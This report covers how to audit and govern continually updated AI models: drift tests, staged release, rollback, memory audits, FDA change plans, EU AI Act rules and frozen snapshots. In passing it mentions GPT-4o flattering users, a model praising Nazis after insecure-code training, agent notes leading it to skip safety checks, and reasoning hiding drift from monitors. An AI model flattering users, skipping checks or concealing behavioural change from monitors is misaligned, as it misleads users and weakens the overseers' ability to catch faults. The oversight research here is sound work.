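Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that each test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, that drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more. In a separate test with 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

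A single test can miss drift if the model reasons before answering. At 75% harmful data, the model looked almost unchanged with reasoning, but the same weights did much worse without it. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four fifths of the drift. The written reasoning was usually as harmless as the answers, so a monitor reading it would probably have missed the change too. Companies sometimes shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing with and without it.

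Measurements of the model's internal activity did reveal the drift. However, earlier training on correct medical advice had moved the power-seeking measurement about twice as far as the later training on harmful advice did. The measurements were therefore better at detecting a change in the model than at showing whether the change was bad.

These measurements suggest that comparing every version with the one that passed the audit can catch a gradual decline that comparing successive versions misses. Suppose each update lowers the share of good answers by 0.1 percentage points, and a test can detect a fall of 3.2 points. Detecting the change from one version to the next would take about 1,000 times as many questions. Against the audited version, the same test would detect the decline after 32 updates, or about a week. A test that can detect only an 11-point fall would take 23 days.

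Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on all 1,752 versions, would give about 88 false alarms a year even if the model never drifted. The developer can require stronger evidence before stopping an update, but then real drift takes longer to detect.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests using such measurements to require that a deployed model stay within a set distance of the version that evaluators tested, with larger drift triggering a new evaluation. Such a rule can only catch drift that the available tests can detect. Kaplan's results come from two small models trained on deliberately harmful data, so the tests' sensitivity on a large commercial model would have to be measured separately.

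### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

Regression tests are a fixed set of tests that a developer reruns after every update to see whether anything got worse. They work best for faults the developer already knows about. After the GPT-4o incident, for example, a developer could add conversations in which users ask for undeserved praise, and block any version that flatters them too much.

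Passing the same tests thousands of times becomes weaker evidence if the developer uses the results to choose training methods and checkpoints. This selects for models that do well on those particular tests, even if nobody trains a model on the tests themselves. Keeping some tests secret from the team that trains the model reduces the problem.

Staged release limits the damage from faults that tests miss. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day and a new version gives dangerous advice once in 50,000 requests. If everyone gets the new version at once, it gives that advice about 83 times in the first hour. If only 1% of users get it, the expected number is about 0.8.

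But there is also about a 43% chance that the advice doesn't appear in that hour, in which case even perfect monitoring would find nothing. A longer trial would provide more evidence, but a company with a five-hour cycle can't run each version for a week before replacing it.

If a fault appears later, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint (a rollback). This is much more reliable than trying to train the fault away, because it restores the old weights exactly. The developer first has to work out which version to restore. If the fault has stayed in the model since it first appeared, the developer can test the middle checkpoint of the year, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Finding the responsible update among 1,752 takes at most 11 tests.

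This search works only if the developer has kept the checkpoints. Storing 3.5 petabytes a year is a significant cost, but one a large AI company can manage. Keeping one checkpoint in ten would cut this to about 350 terabytes and still narrow a fault to a range of ten updates. An auditor also needs a record of which version served which user and when, along with the training data, rewards and code for each update. A hash chain can help protect those records.

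Rolling a model back to an earlier checkpoint can't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also discards anything useful the model has learned since that checkpoint, including fixes for other faults. If the model stores notes outside its weights, the developer may have to restore those separately.

### Testing the learning process

Some systems learn differently for each user, so there may be millions of versions in use at once. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that testing these systems after every change is infeasible. They propose testing how the system tends to change over time.

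Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories with different users and tasks, including deliberate attempts to corrupt the copies. At regular intervals, they would pause learning and test each copy. They could then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. If the forecasts became unreliable or predicted trouble, an automatic circuit breaker would pause learning or restore an earlier state.

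Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles. The system might be chaotic, like the weather, so tiny differences in its experience lead to very different behaviour later. It might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulations. Simulations can prove that a problem exists by producing one bad history, but they can't rule problems out, however many good histories they produce.

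The paper sets out a research programme and has no results for a complete system of this kind. It recommends that developers choose learning methods that make behaviour easier to predict, and limit how much a system can learn before someone tests it again. A limit on learning would also restrict how much the system could adapt to each user, which is one of the main reasons to want continual learning.

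### Memories that people can read and delete

A system that learns by storing text is easier to control, because an operator can delete one note and leave everything else unchanged. With a log of every note that the agent adds, changes or deletes, an auditor could also reconstruct what the memory contained at any past moment.

Reading notes doesn't always reveal which ones are harmful, as the experiments with harmless lessons showed. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to test a single note by its effects. The researchers freeze an agent's memory partway through a series of tasks, then compare the agent's results on later tasks with and without that note.

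In one of their series, the structure of a database changes after task 20, and the researchers freeze the memory after task 30. A note that helped on the first 20 tasks could mislead the agent on the last ten, and this comparison can detect that.

Testing every note in a large memory this way would take many runs. With 500 notes and ten tasks, the agent would need 5,000 runs with a note removed, before any repeats to reduce noise. The method can also miss harmful notes. If two notes each lead the agent to skip a safety check, removing either one alone makes no difference, so both appear harmless.

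Deleting a note may not remove all its effects, since the agent may have used it to write other notes. Even so, text memories are currently the easiest form of continual learning to audit. Freezing the model's weights makes auditing easier still, because any change in the agent's behaviour must then come from its memory, tools or instructions.

### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Medical device regulators have already had to decide how to regulate software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

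The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts:

- a description of each planned modification
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing it
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

An earlier version of the FDA guidance explicitly includes devices that update themselves automatically. Its six example devices include software that analyses skin lesions, adjusts ventilator settings or checks the placement of feeding tubes. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the manufacturer has to submit a new application if a change isn't in the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria.

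For example, the maker of the skin lesion software might plan to retrain it on images from a new camera. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 95% of the melanomas in a fixed set of images, with separate minimums for different skin tones. Anyone with the images and the new version could check whether it met those requirements.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. These systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the original conformity assessment must have covered these changes.

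Article 15(4) deals with a different danger of continual learning, that a system's biased outputs will affect the data it later learns from. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects most applicants from one university and then learns mainly from the careers of people it accepted. It may never receive the evidence that would correct its mistake. A plan for future updates would have to address this feedback as well as each new version's test results.

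The European rule may provide less outside scrutiny than the American one. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas providers of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including those used for recruitment, carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

### Whether a plan can cover a general-purpose model

A change control plan works best when a device has a narrow task and the developer can measure success. A general-purpose model writes code, discusses medical symptoms and operates other software, often in ways its developer didn't expect. The developer can say in advance what data it will use, how it will train the model and which tests it will run, but it can't list every effect the training will have. For example, training a model to write insecure code has unexpectedly led it to praise Nazis.

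Article 43 refers to changes in a system's "performance", which suggests that describing the training procedure is not enough. A provider could promise to keep the model above certain scores on a list of tests, but this would cover only the behaviour those tests measure. Bakman and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee based only on black-box tests of the original model, so the provider would still have to test each new version.

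A plan is more realistic for a specific product built on a general-purpose model. A company that sells a tool for sorting job applications could set acceptable error rates for different groups of applicants and test the tool against them after each update. It would also need advance notice from its supplier of changes to the underlying model, because an unannounced change could leave the company selling a system that no longer matched its plan.

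A plan for the general-purpose model itself could still specify when to stop. It might limit drift from the audited version, require a rollback when certain tests fail, and let outside auditors inspect the results. This would commit the developer to a process for handling unexpected changes, but a regulator could not use the plan to predict what the next version will do.

### Freezing and releasing audited snapshots

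The simplest way to keep an audit relevant is to freeze the weights. A developer could collect feedback continuously but train a new version only once every three months, give it to auditors for 30 days, and release exactly the version they examined. Users would keep the previous version until then. Winfield's reader suggested something close to this for autonomous systems in 2017, and leading AI developers appear to release most of their models in a similar way.

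Four audits a year are much more practical than 1,752. Auditors have time to investigate unexpected results, and other researchers can repeat the audit's tests on the same weights. When something goes wrong, investigators know which model was responsible. One large update may be at least as risky as many small ones, so the advantage comes mainly from better testing of each version.

Small trainable layers on top of a frozen model don't provide the same assurance. Removing them restores the original model exactly, but while they are in place they can change its behaviour a great deal, so an auditor has to test the model and the layers together. Kaplan, Alssum and colleagues, and Bach and colleagues all used this technique, changing only a small set of added weights.

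Freezing a model can also make it less safe. A frozen model keeps its known faults and outdated information until the next release. Attackers have more time to find inputs that make it fail, and those inputs keep working. Its failure rate can also rise without any change to its weights, because people start using it for new purposes or the websites and software it works with change. An audit shows how the model behaved under the test conditions, which may change within three months.

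Between releases, developers can reduce these drawbacks with web search, filters and changes to the model's instructions. These measures also change the system that the auditors examined, so developers have to test and record them, but they are easier to inspect and reverse than changes to the weights. If these measures can't fix a serious fault, developers could withdraw the affected feature or release an emergency update after a shorter audit.

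The update schedule should therefore depend on what the system can do. A bad code suggestion from Cursor's Tab usually wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time, so frequent updates can be worth the risk. An agent that can transfer money or delete medical records should be updated less often, because one bad version could do more damage than months of small improvements would prevent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that evaluators state how long their results remain valid and what would trigger a new evaluation. Results for a frozen model need an expiry date too, but auditors can base it on changes in the outside world without predicting what the model will learn.
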